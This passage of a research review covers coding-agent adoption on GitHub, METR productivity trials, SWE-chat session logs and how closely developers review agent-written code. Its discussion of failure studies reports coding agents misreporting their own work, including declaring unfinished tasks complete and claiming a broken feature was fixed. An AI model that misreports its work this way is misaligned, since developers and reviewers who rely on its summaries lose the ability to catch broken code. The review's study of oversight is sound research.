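The researchers call the higher figure a very rough approximation. It is too low if people who keep an agent's files private also tend to switch off its labels, and too high if many projects have files but no labelled commits because they tried an agent and gave up. To test the second possibility, the researchers took 500 projects where the visible share of agent commits had fallen to zero. Half had since added or changed instructions for an agent, which suggests that many of them were still using one. False alarms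 are a smaller problem. The researchers checked about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand, and only around 1% were clear mistakes.

Some of these files list the actions an agent may take without asking, so they could also reveal something about autonomy. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), by the same researchers, suggests using such lists to compare repositories that give agents a lot of freedom with those that supervise them closely. Their adoption study doesn't make this comparison. It would miss any permissions that developers keep in their personal settings.

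### What changes with age and size

The researchers ranked the projects by several characteristics, divided each ranking into tenths, and calculated how many projects in each tenth had traces of an agent's files:

| Characteristic | Lowest tenth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 26.4% | 8.0% |
| Lines of code | 6.9% | 15.9% |
| Contributors | 9.7% | 17.9% |

Most of the drop with age comes very early, so the result supports the maturity explanation less than it seems to. The youngest tenth of projects were about a year old or less. In the next tenth the rate was already down to 14.4%, and it took another decade of project age to reach 8.0%. If tangled code were the main obstacle, you would expect a steadier decline, because code keeps getting more tangled after its second year. The early drop fits the simpler explanation that someone starting a project chooses the tools from scratch,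 while an established team has to change its habits.

The result for size is the opposite of what the maturity explanation predicts. One likely reason is that a project with more contributors has more people who might introduce an agent. Another is that agents need more explanation in a large codebase. A developer can describe a small program in the prompt, but a team with 300,000 lines of code may want a permanent file that lists where things are and what the agent mustn't touch, in which case the file partly reflects the team's effort to restrict the agent.

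Large projects were more likely to have an agent but less likely to use it heavily. Among projects that had made at least ten commits since adopting agents, the researchers called use "pervasive" where agents had a part in more than 20% of commits. Use was pervasive in 18% of projects with an agent's files, or 24% excluding those with no labelled commits. Pervasive use became less common as projects grew, though it was still found in more than 5% of the largest tenth by lines of code.

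This could mean that developers on large projects delegate less, but it could also be a composition effect. For example, a developer who has an agent write everything gives it the same autonomy whether she works alone or on a team. But agents would account for 100% of the project's commits if she works alone, and only 4% if she works with 24 equally active colleagues who don't use agents.

Age mattered much less once a project had adopted an agent. The youngest tenth of projects tended to use agents more heavily, but there was no clear trend among the rest. Three-year-old and ten-year-old projects, for example, had similar shares of agent commits. Old code may therefore delay adoption more than it limits how people use agents afterwards.

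### Projects that started after agents arrived

The original sample contains no project created after August 2025. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes and colleagues, 2026) covers 12,794 projects created since then. By early April 2026, between 72% and 76% of them had adopted an agent. Rerunning the same analysis on the older projects gave 26% to 33%. The new projects also used agents more heavily. Agents contributed to more than a fifth of commits in 41% of the new projects with an agent's files, compared with 21% of the older ones.

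The true gap is probably smaller than the measured one, because the entry requirements favor new projects that use agents. A new project had about seven months at most to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, while an older one had years. Agents make it much easier to reach those thresholds quickly. The researchers acknowledge this possible bias. Many of the new projects also build tools for AI agents, and their developers are presumably keen to use agents themselves.

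Differences within the new sample also suggest that the age figures reflect more than maturity. Of the very youngest projects, 72% had an agent's files, compared with 44% of those about half a year old, and code can't mature much in six months. A project that reaches 100 commits within a few weeks is very likely to have had an agent's help.

Among new projects, heavy agent use was about equally common at every size by lines of code, whereas among older projects it declined as size increased. The largest tenth of new projects had at least 220,000 lines each, all written within a few months, and agents may well have written most of that code. Line count is therefore a worse guide to a project's maturity than it used to be.

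Even these high figures may miss a lot of agent use. In the new projects, the typical commit without an agent label added 29 lines, compared with 10 in the older projects. The researchers think it implausible that people suddenly started writing three times as much per commit, and suspect that agents wrote many of the new projects' unlabeled commits. If so, the gap in heavy use between new and old projects is wider than measured.

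The numbers also go out of date quickly. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found 315,426 projects with at least one agent-attributed commit between December 2025 and April 2026. Within those projects, agents' share of commits, excluding ordinary bots, rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. Some of the increase comes from how the projects were selected, since a project that first used an agent in March still counts towards December's total and lowers that month's share. Even so, after a fourfold rise in three months, accurate studies done a few months apart can report very different shares.

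### Team size and who reviews the agent's work

*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) examined how teams of different sizes handle agents' pull requests. It analyzed 25,264 pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code from May to July 2025, in 2,361 repositories with at least 100 stars. For each project, Raida and Hou calculated a participation ratio, the share of its contributors who reviewed, discussed, changed, merged or closed at least one of these pull requests.

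The ratio was far higher in small teams. Team size accounted for about 62% of the variation between projects, a very large effect for a study of this kind, but the way the ratio is calculated could produce the entire effect.

Suppose that in every project exactly one person deals with agents. In a three-person project the ratio is 0.33, and in a fifty-person project it is 0.02. With the team sizes that Raida and Hou used, the groups don't even overlap:

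| Contributors | Lowest ratio with one participant | Highest ratio with one participant |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 6–15 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 16 or more | Close to 0 | 0.06 |

Every small project would score higher than every medium-sized one, and every medium-sized one higher than every large one, even though people behaved identically in all of them. The actual results are close to this. A randomly chosen small project would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen large one more than 99% of the time. Raida and Hou repeated the test with cutoffs at 20 and 100 contributors and found an even stronger effect, but that version has the same flaw, because one person in 20 is still a larger share than one in 21.

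The ratio also understates agent use in old projects because it counts everyone who has ever had a commit accepted as a contributor, including people who left years ago and never had the chance to use an agent. Small teams may have a larger share of their members using agents, but this measure can't show it.

Counting pull requests avoids the problem. The median project had one or two agent pull requests in three months, regardless of team size. The averages were 50.2 for small projects, 5.6 for medium-sized ones and 6.7 for large ones, because a few small projects had enormous numbers of pull requests. But these averages can't all be right, because multiplying them by the number of projects in each group gives a total of about 30,200 pull requests, roughly 5,000 more than the study contains.

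In 79% of the study's pull requests, one person both reviewed the agent's work and committed code. In another 10%, one person reviewed the work and only the agent wrote code. The remaining 11% involved two or more people. Larger teams shared the work more often, but they too usually had a single reviewer.

A solo developer has nobody else to review the code, so some of the difference between small and large teams is unavoidable. The 79% may also overstate how much people edited the agents' code. According to Robbes and colleagues, Codex doesn't sign its commits, so code that Codex wrote alone could appear under its user's name. A recorded review also doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the code. Large projects still seem more likely to have a second person review an agent's code before it goes into the product, a form of scrutiny that permission settings don't capture.

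### Why mature code could restrain delegation or help it

An insurance company's 20-year-old claims program might round some payments down because of a rule that a former employee added after a legal dispute and never documented. If two other programs depend on the rounded amounts and no automated test covers them, an agent asked to "tidy up the rounding" could remove the rule, pass every test and cause the company to underpay or overpay thousands of customers. Unwritten knowledge, hidden dependencies, weak tests and many users all make such a mistake more likely or more harmful. A startup's month-old program has few of these problems, and the programmer can probably still remember why the code works as it does.

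But old code can also make delegation safer. If the insurer's program had 5,000 good tests, one of them might fail as soon as the agent changed the rule, and the agent could correct itself without anyone stepping in. Established projects often have a review process too, and they have old bug reports, which Chauhan of StrongDM's team recommends using to build checks. Robbes and colleagues also found that Rust, a programming language with unusually strict automatic checks, is about twice as common among new projects that use agents as among older ones. They suggest that its detailed error messages help agents.

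On this view, a project's age matters less than how much of it the team has documented and tested. Leaving an agent unsupervised on a neglected old program is a bad idea, but a well-tested old program may suit unsupervised work better than a new one with no tests. The GitHub studies don't measure test quality, so they can't separate its effect from that of age.

Reviewing agents' work also takes time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using records of coding, tasks and meetings from 718 firms. Agents made coding more productive, but the gain in finished software was smaller. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. So a company with thorough review can let agents work unsupervised, but only as fast as its reviewers can check the changes.

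New code can quickly become hard to work with. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared 806 repositories that adopted Cursor, half of them less than a year and a half old, with 1,380 similar ones that didn't. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and the code's complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The researchers found that this build-up slowed later work. Most of the repositories had adopted Cursor by March 2025, and newer agents may write tidier code. Still, the result fits HumanLayer's experience and suggests that a startup can't count on its code staying easy for agents to work with.

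### METR's trials on mature projects

The best-known evidence that agents struggle with mature code comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code and 710 contributors. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most of those who used AI chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

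Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five. Two concern the code. Developers reported that AI did worse in large, complex repositories and that it lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. AI also slowed developers down more on tasks they knew well. This familiarity is a separate explanation from the project's maturity, because an expert who already knows which line to change has little to gain from an agent, while someone new to the same old codebase might gain a lot.

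The trial included only mature projects. The researchers said their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects, but they didn't test this. The trial also measured speed, not autonomy. The developers thought the AI was helping even though it slowed them down, so if they had chosen their permission settings based on that belief, the slowdown wouldn't have led them to delegate less.

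METR's next trial included younger code. It started in August 2025 and is the subject of *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Ten of the original developers took part again, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. This time AI seemed to save time:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
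| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The new developers gained less from AI, whereas they should have gained more if mature code were what limited its benefit. The intervals overlap so much, though, that the difference may be chance.

METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off more people. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The tasks where AI helps most were therefore the most likely to be missing, so the true time savings were probably larger.

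Agents have since improved so much that the 2025 result is mainly of historical interest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on METR's tests of public models, that the abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, people had eight hours to speed up an AI training script using one of two Claude models. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But a single script is very different from a million-line codebase, so METR's recent work doesn't show whether mature code is still harder for agents.

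### Old code and large organizations

Enterprises are larger than startups and tend to have older code, so comparing them combines differences in size and code age. Those differences don't always go together. StrongDM's team wrote new code inside an established company, and a ten-person firm may depend on a product it has been patching since 2010.

Two organizations account for the higher rate of agent use that the first GitHub study found among prominent organizations. In 20 of the most prominent organizations on GitHub, 17.2% of projects had traces of an agent's files, against 12.1% overall. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, had a rate of 25.8% across 938 projects, and the home-automation project ioBroker had introduced agents in all 48 of its repositories. Without those two, the rate is about 11.8%, slightly below the overall figure. The other 18 range from 2.3% at HashiCorp, which makes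 tools for managing cloud systems, to 35.4% at Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. The list also includes volunteer-driven projects such as the Rust language, so it isn't a sample of enterprises.

The follow-up study gives separate rates for older and newer projects at seven companies, which lets readers compare projects of different ages within the same organizations. The companies are Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Google, JetBrains, Alibaba and Hugging Face, and together they had 2,276 older projects and 122 newer ones.

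| Share with an agent's files | Older projects | Newer projects |
|---|---|---|
| Seven large or well-known companies | 22% | 62% |
| All projects in the sample | 15% | 60% |

New projects at the companies had an agent's files at nearly the same rate as new projects elsewhere. Within the companies, new projects were nearly three times as likely as old ones to have these files. The rates were 63% for new projects and 31% for old ones at Microsoft, and 75% and 17% at Amazon. The companies' policies on agents presumably apply to both new and old projects, so a general reluctance to take risks can't easily explain the gap between them.

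One developer created more new repositories with traces of agents than Microsoft did. A study that treats each repository as a separate case gives such a person a lot of weight, and the repositories don't show whether the work was a hobby or a business.

These comparisons have the same selection problem as the rest of the follow-up, and the sample is small, at 122 projects. Companies also choose which code to publish. They may treat an internal billing system more strictly than a public library, or their developers may use agents more heavily on it because the employer pays for the tokens. But the results suggest that when enterprises seem slow to adopt agents, the age of their projects explains more of the delay than the size of the organization.

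It is harder to establish whether the same holds for autonomy, because that would take data on permissions as well as on the employer and the code. METR collected some of this data in a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026. People at startups reported larger gains from AI than others did (METR, 2026), though they may have overestimated those gains, as developers did in the 2025 trial. The survey also asked what permissions people give their agents and how they review the work, but METR has not yet analyzed those answers.

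## Open-source and hobby developers in logged sessions

Logs of complete working sessions can reveal more about autonomy than repositories because they include the developer's instructions, the agent's actions and the developer's reactions. SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 such logs from open-source developers. Agents wrote nearly all the code in 41% of the sessions, but the developers in those sessions objected to the agents' work about as often as developers who wrote more of the code themselves. There is much less evidence about hobbyists. No one seems to have directly measured whether they let agents work with little supervision because little can go wrong, as many people assume.

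### How SWE-chat tracks who wrote each line

The logs come from developers who chose to install an open-source program from the company Entire. The program records each coding-agent session and stores it alongside the project's code. Baumann and colleagues searched GitHub for these records, and by September 2026 they had sessions from 589 users in 707 public repositories. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

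Entire's program also takes snapshots of the code during a session, so it can work out who wrote each line the developer commits. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines, and the developer deletes 20 of them and adds 10. The commit has 90 lines, of which the agent wrote 80, so the agent's share is 89%. The researchers also replay the agent's edits to calculate how much of its work survived, which is 80% in this example. The program can attribute code only to the agents it logs, so code a developer pastes from a chatbot in a browser presumably counts as the developer's own.

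The researchers divided the sessions into three groups by the agent's share of the committed code:

| | Agent wrote at least 99% | Both wrote some | Developer wrote all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| Agent's lines that survived | 65% | 56% | Not applicable |
| Median AI cost per 100 committed lines | $2.71 | $0.92 | $1.33 |
| Median time per 100 committed lines | 10.7 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 7.6 minutes |
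| New security findings per 1,000 lines | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

In sessions where developers wrote all the code themselves, they used the agent to explain code, find bugs or handle version control. Across the collection, 18% of prompts were questions about existing code and 12% were requests for new code.

The share of agent-written sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the most recent months. Some of this rise may reflect a change in which developers were logged. Entire launched its program publicly on 10 February, so many of the earliest sessions probably came from its own engineers, whose repository still accounts for about 16% of the total. The number of repositories then more than tripled between April and September, and the developers who joined may have worked this way all along. The trend is statistically significant in a mixed-effects regression, which can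 account for repeated sessions from the same source, so developers' habits probably changed too.

### Corrections and interruptions

Baumann and colleagues labeled sessions "vibe coding" based on who wrote the code, not on whether anyone read it. Their data suggest that many developers in the agent-written sessions were closely involved. In Claude Code sessions, about 46% of prompts contained an objection to what the agent had just done, regardless of group, and developers interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so in many sessions the agent probably wrote all the code over a series of short exchanges rather than in one unsupervised run. From January to September, the share of agent-written sessions more than doubled, while the rates of objection and interruption stayed fairly level.

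The researchers' count of objections includes reports that something didn't work, so an objection doesn't prove that anyone read the code. In one session, a user sent a screenshot showing that a feature the agent had declared fixed was still broken. The objection rate was 74% of prompts for work on the visible parts of apps and websites, one of the highest for any topic, perhaps because people can see those mistakes on the screen.

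The "expert nitpicker" label, which applied to 37% of agent-written sessions, is better evidence that developers understood the code, since it depends on their giving precise technical instructions. But a language model assigned the labels, and it was prompted to favor "expert nitpicker" over "other" for anyone with specific technical demands, even if they rarely corrected the agent. In a test on 100 sessions, the model's label matched the human experts' label 69% of the time. A different model identified objections, and its judgment of whether a prompt contained one matched people's in 79% of test cases. Errors that frequent could hide a real difference between the three groups.

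Session logs can also miss some of the scrutiny developers give an agent's work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat's first release. They found 16,118 cases where a developer's objection revealed that the agent had gone wrong, but only 9% were visibly resolved in the conversation. In the rest, the developer may have given up, moved on or fixed the code by hand, and the researchers note that chat logs don't show developers silently discarding or editing the agent's work. In 23% of the 16,118 cases, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by declaring an unfinished task complete, so a developer who trusts the agent's summaries will sometimes accept broken code.

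Developers in SWE-chat were especially likely to step in when the agent had finished planning and was about to start work. Requests to leave planning mode made up only 0.1% of the agent's actions but were the last action in about 15% of interrupted turns. Stepping in at this point lets developers decide what the agent builds, even if it writes all the code. The pattern fits Anthropic's finding that users reject plans far more often than permission prompts.

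### What agent-written code costs

About 59% of all agent-produced lines ended up in a commit, up from 44% in the April release. Developers removed 30%, and the agents themselves rewrote 8%. More of the agents' work survived in agent-written sessions than in shared ones. The agents may have done better work there, or the developers may have been less critical, and Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. The true survival rate is probably lower than 59%, because the collection omits sessions that developers abandoned without committing anything.

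Agent-written code cost about three times as much per committed line as code from shared sessions. Part of this gap arises because the researchers divided the cost of the AI by all committed lines, including those the developer wrote. If an agent writes 100 lines for $2.71 and the developer adds another 100 by hand, the cost falls to about $1.36 per 100 lines, although the agent's work and price are the same. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the developer's time. At $100 an hour, the difference of $1.79 per 100 lines would pay for about one minute, so it would hardly matter to an employer. It might matter more to a hobbyist who enjoys programming and pays for her own tokens.

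Agent-written commits introduced roughly one security finding for every 2,100 lines, about 3.8 times the rate of human-written commits. The researchers used Semgrep, a static-analysis tool that searches source code for known dangerous patterns. They ran it on each project before and after every commit and counted the new warnings in the changed files. Semgrep applies the same rules whoever wrote the code, so the comparison is fairer than one that relies on reviewers who might know an agent was involved.

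A static-analysis tool can find a suspicious pattern, but it can't show that an attacker can exploit it. A command built from user input is dangerous on a public website but may be harmless in a script that only its author runs. The tool can also miss flaws that have no recognizable pattern, such as a booking site letting any visitor see other customers' details.

Two rules produced 46% of all the new findings. The more common one, at 33%, flags projects whose automated build process refers to an outside tool by a version name that the tool's owner can later point to different code. This is a weakness if someone hijacks the tool, but it isn't a flaw in the program. The breakdown by rule combines all three groups, so it doesn't show whether the gap would be as large without these two rules.

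Commit size may also distort the comparison. All commits together had 0.13 findings per 1,000 lines, barely above the rate for human-written commits. If that figure pools all the lines, agent-written commits can account for at most about 6% of the lines, despite making up 41% of sessions. The other commits must then be much larger on average, and very large commits often contain copied libraries or generated files. These could lower the findings per line even if people don't write safer code. The 3.8 figure is therefore good evidence that agent-written commits trigger more warnings per line, but it doesn't reliably measure how much more dangerous they are.

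### The argument from low stakes

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post in February 2025. He described accepting every change without reading it, pasting in error messages without comment, and asking for random changes until a stubborn bug went away. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Karpathy is a very skilled programmer who could have understood the code, but he didn't read it because little depended on the result.

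Willison advises beginners to consider how much harm a bug could do before deciding whether to read the code. He sees no problem if a personal tool fails and only its author suffers. But he warns that even a small project can expose a password or private data, overload someone else's website, or run up thousands of dollars in charges on a service without a spending limit.

The low-stakes argument also applies only to the finished program. It can justify leaving a recipe app's code unread, but it does not justify building the app in bypass mode on a computer that holds anything valuable.

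Developers may be more careful when more depends on their software. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that some experienced developers avoid vibe coding partly because other people rely on their software.

A more recent survey suggests the opposite. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports on 203 developers who use coding agents, 65 of whom worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. These 65 reported approving agents' actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. They may use agents more and have grown tired of the prompts, or they may rely on other safeguards. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions because so many were careless, duplicate or suspicious. Still,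 the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people automatically pay more attention when the stakes are higher.

Stakes also matter less to people who come to trust the agent. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) still considers it irresponsible to vibe code software for other people. Yet he no longer reviews every line, even in production software, because agents now do routine tasks correctly so often. He compares this to relying on another team's software at a large company, where he would read the code only if something went wrong. He is uneasy about the comparison because a team has a reputation to lose and an agent doesn't. He also worries that each success makes him more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment.

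### Recorded sessions by four programmers

Even programmers who say they are vibe coding often look at the code. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, studied recordings programmers had posted on YouTube and Twitch. They chose five of 35 videos, which together show four skilled programmers working for about eight and a half hours. All four reviewed the code at least lightly, usually by scanning the highlighted changes for familiar names and structures. One accepted a large set of changes within two seconds because he could tell at a glance that they were what he wanted.

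How much they checked varied with the project:

- A man making an animated diagram accepted code with minimal inspection. When he got an error, he refused to fix it himself because he wanted to follow Karpathy's description.
- A woman adding features to a gaming website with about 150,000 lines of code insisted on reviewing the changes before releasing them. A viewer objected that "code review is not vibe coding".
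- A man building a website to help international students apply for jobs, with accounts and payments, didn't believe in "blindly following the AI". He read the code and compared it with documentation.
- A man extending an app that answers questions about code frequently rejected the agent's suggestions, and said reviewing them helped him stay in control.

The least consequential project, a diagram, got the least scrutiny, which is consistent with the low-stakes argument. But the diagram was also the easiest of the four projects to check by eye, and with only four people, the difference could be due to personality. The programmers were also performing for an audience, and one decided to "just wing it" instead of testing part of his app, apparently to keep the video moving.

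Another reason the study is a weak test of Karpathy's claim is that its sample contains hardly anything like a throwaway weekend project. Sarkar and Drosos deliberately favored serious, realistic projects over demonstration toys, and at least three of the four programmers were building something for other people to use. The study shows that within two months of Karpathy's post, people were using the term "vibe coding" for work that involved reading code, but not how they behave when nobody is watching and nothing depends on the result.

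### Weekends and holidays

Another way to look for hobbyists is to compare weekday and weekend usage. In data from spring 2026, Anthropic found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. These figures cover its chat products and Cowork, an agent for general office work. Personal use of Claude Code also rose on weekends, but from a lower level. On weekends, Claude Code users spent relatively less time on the internal workings of business software and more on designing AI agents, games and automated trading.

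Many of these weekend projects are not the throwaway kind Karpathy described. Automated trading can lose real money, and Anthropic also found that conversations about starting a business peak on Saturdays and Sundays. About half of weekend conversations in the chat products and Cowork still weren't personal, so the day of the week doesn't reliably separate hobbyists from people at work.

Anthropic hasn't published any measure of autonomy by day of the week. Games are among the products where users leave the most decisions to the AI, so if people build more games on weekends, agents probably have somewhat more freedom then. The reason could be the kind of software rather than a more relaxed attitude, since a game leaves many more choices open than a bug fix does.

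Claude Code's longest turns shortened after mid-January, and Anthropic guesses that this was partly because people had gone back to work after spending the holidays on hobby projects. That is plausible, but the timing only partly supports it. The longest turns had been growing steadily since late September. If holiday projects had been the main cause of that growth, the turns should have lengthened sharply in late December.

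The doubling of the user base could explain the decline by itself. If one turn in 1,000 lasts more than 45 minutes, and newcomers who never let the agent run that long double the total number of turns, then only one turn in 2,000 lasts that long. The 99.9th percentile falls even though nobody has changed their habits. If hobby projects produce longer turns, the longest turns should also be longer on weekends than on weekdays. Anthropic could check this, but its published chart shows seven-day averages, which hide any such difference.

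### The missing comparison between work and home

Public repositories mix hobby and paid work, so they can't show how much autonomy hobbyists in particular give coding agents. Baumann and colleagues classified each SWE-chat repository by purpose and audience, but not by whether anyone was paid to work on it. Hobbyists who keep their experiments private don't appear in the data. People who install a program to keep a searchable record of every AI-assisted change may also be more careful than most.

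No published study appears to compare how the same developers use coding agents at work and at home. The nearest evidence is self-reported. For example, 31% in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they were more careful with permission requests at work.

Wu and colleagues asked each developer to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in up to 11 activities, such as testing, planning and documentation. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in the ratings, and average differences between activities accounted for 2%. This suggests that people have a general level of comfort with agents, which might be similar at work and on hobby projects. But the other 70% is unexplained, and some of it could come from individual developers giving agents more autonomy in some activities than in others. Developers also didn't rate the same activity separately for work and personal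 projects.

SWE-chat might eventually allow a better comparison, since 78% of its users contributed more than one session. Researchers could find users who log both personal projects and an employer's open-source code, and compare how often they interrupt the agent and how much of its work they keep in each. The researchers would still need to ask those users which projects were personal and which were for work, and whether they had read the code.

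## Students and professional developers: who reads the agent's code

Researchers can rarely tell from session logs whether a developer read the agent's code, but they often can by watching people work. In 2025, one team watched students build an app with an AI tool, and another watched professionals work on their own projects. The students mostly tried out the running app, while most of the professionals read every change. Neither study included adults who can't program. In a 2026 survey, people without programming training were about as likely as professionals to agree that they carefully test or review AI-generated code, but professionals were the most likely to say they always check it. People who can't read code probably also miss faults that don't show on the screen.

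### Students building a budget app

For *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025), Geng, Mulla and colleagues recruited nine students from an introductory programming course and ten from an advanced software engineering course. Each student had an hour to build a web app that tracks spending against a monthly budget. They used Replit, which builds apps from written instructions and by default shows the running app rather than the code. Beforehand, the students had half an hour of training that included how to find the code.

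The researchers recorded the students' screens and labeled 1,830 actions:

| What the student did | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tried out or reloaded the app | 1,164 | 63.6% |
| Wrote a prompt | 377 | 20.6% |
| Managed Replit's work, for example by accepting a change | 154 | 8.4% |
| Read or edited code or error logs | 135 | 7.4% |

These figures count actions rather than time, so the 7.4% doesn't mean that students spent 7.4% of their hour reading code. A student who reads a file for four minutes and then runs eight ten-second tests has spent three quarters of that time reading, but reading is only one of the nine actions. The researchers also counted reading only when a student spent "significant time" on it, so the figures leave out quick glances at the code.

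The students tested often but not very thoroughly. They tried ordinary inputs in about 92% of their 1,164 interactions with the app. They tried something unusual, such as a negative number or an empty field, in only 26, and nobody wrote an automated test. Geng and colleagues think many students never got to more thorough testing because basic features kept breaking. Students asked the AI to fix something in 61% of their prompts.

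One of Replit's two AI helpers needs the user's approval before it changes the code, and the students accepted 105 of its changes. Five of the nine introductory students never spent significant time reading code or logs, so some of them probably approved changes they hadn't read. A record of approvals is therefore not enough to show that students supervised the helper closely.

### Introductory and advanced students

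| | Introductory (9 students) | Advanced (10 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Read code or logs | 4 | 9 |
| Edited code or logs | 2 | 3 |
| Tried at least one unusual input | 4 | 6 |
| Referred to specific code in a prompt | 1 | 7 |
| Average share of prompts with almost no useful detail | 29% | 8% |

The students differed most clearly in how they described problems. An advanced student asked whether line 118 of a file passed on the correct data. Introductory students more often wrote things like "it's still not working", which leaves the AI to find the fault. A student who can point to the faulty line keeps more control over how the agent fixes it, even if the agent writes all the code.

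The difference in reading is less certain. With so few students, a gap as large as nine out of ten against four out of nine would appear by chance about 6% of the time. A student's course is also only a rough guide to skill. The two introductory students who edited code were the only ones in their group who thought they could write and debug intermediate programs.

*Can you feel the vibes?* (2025) found a similar pattern at a hackathon. Teams of only computer science students fixed bugs in the generated code by hand, while teams with mixed backgrounds tended to refine their prototypes through AI tools.

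Students are an imperfect stand-in for non-programmers, because even the introductory group was learning Java and had to write tests for its assignments. An adult who has never programmed would probably read even less of the agent's code.

### How professionals planned and reviewed

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* observed 13 developers with 3 to 25 years of experience for 45 minutes each, and surveyed another 99. The observed developers brought their own tasks, and five worked on production software.

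Nine of the 13 developers worked in areas they knew well and reviewed every change the agent made. Three others had unfamiliar tasks. They didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and checked what the program did. Two of them stopped the agent from installing extra software packages, and the third used a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain an unfamiliar codebase.

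The three developers who didn't necessarily read the code had five to nine years of experience, so professional skill doesn't guarantee that someone will read it. Their familiarity with that kind of code seems to have mattered more, though three people are too few to be sure. They could also recognize a questionable package or trace an error, so they did more than click through the app.

The professionals also limited the agent's work in advance. All 11 who were adding features contributed to the plan, whether they wrote it, corrected the agent's draft or had the agent polish their own. Two of the plans had at least 70 steps, but the developers who made them never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The typical developer averaged about two steps per prompt. Some students learned to limit the agent's work only after things went wrong. Four of the 19 abandoned their first attempt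 and started again, three of them mainly to make their requests simpler.

The survey answers mostly agree with the observations. Respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time. Twenty-three said agents were unsuitable for producing code that nobody checks or corrects, while five said they were suitable. But the researchers recruited respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% of the people they contacted replied. The 13 observed developers knew someone was watching, which may have made them more careful.

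Skill may not explain the whole difference between the students' 7.4% and the professionals' nine out of 13. Replit keeps code out of sight, while most of the professionals worked in editors that display it. The students were also building a practice app that nobody would depend on. A professional who spent an hour making a budget app in Replit might well click around in it much as the students did.

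### The same faults at different levels of skill

A fairer comparison gives everyone the same tool and tasks. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six small tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the researchers had planted a fault that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants knew these tests covered only basic functions. To find the fault, they could read the code, run it with their own inputs or question the agent.

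| Self-rated skill | People | Planted faults found and fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The beginners fixed only about two of their 12 faults. Skill clearly helped, but even the advanced programmers missed over 40% of the faults. All these rates are imprecise because the groups were small. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. Knowing how to program may therefore help people catch an agent's mistakes in a way that practice with agents doesn't.

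In 79% of the cases where people missed a fault, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the task in those cases, compared with 10.8 minutes when they found the fault, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

An obvious failure seems to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught half of the hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one in 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small too, but they fit Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews with 12 other regular users of AI, one of whom said they look closely at an agent's work only when something has gone wrong.

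### Adults without programming training

Even the beginners in that experiment could write simple scripts. In February 2026, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe surveyed a group that included people with less experience for *From Prompting to Verification* (2026). Their 162 respondents all used AI to generate software and were divided equally between professionals, novices and "non-developers" with no formal training or professional experience. They call the practice vibe coding and define it as writing prompts and judging the result mainly by running it, which doesn't rule out reading the code.

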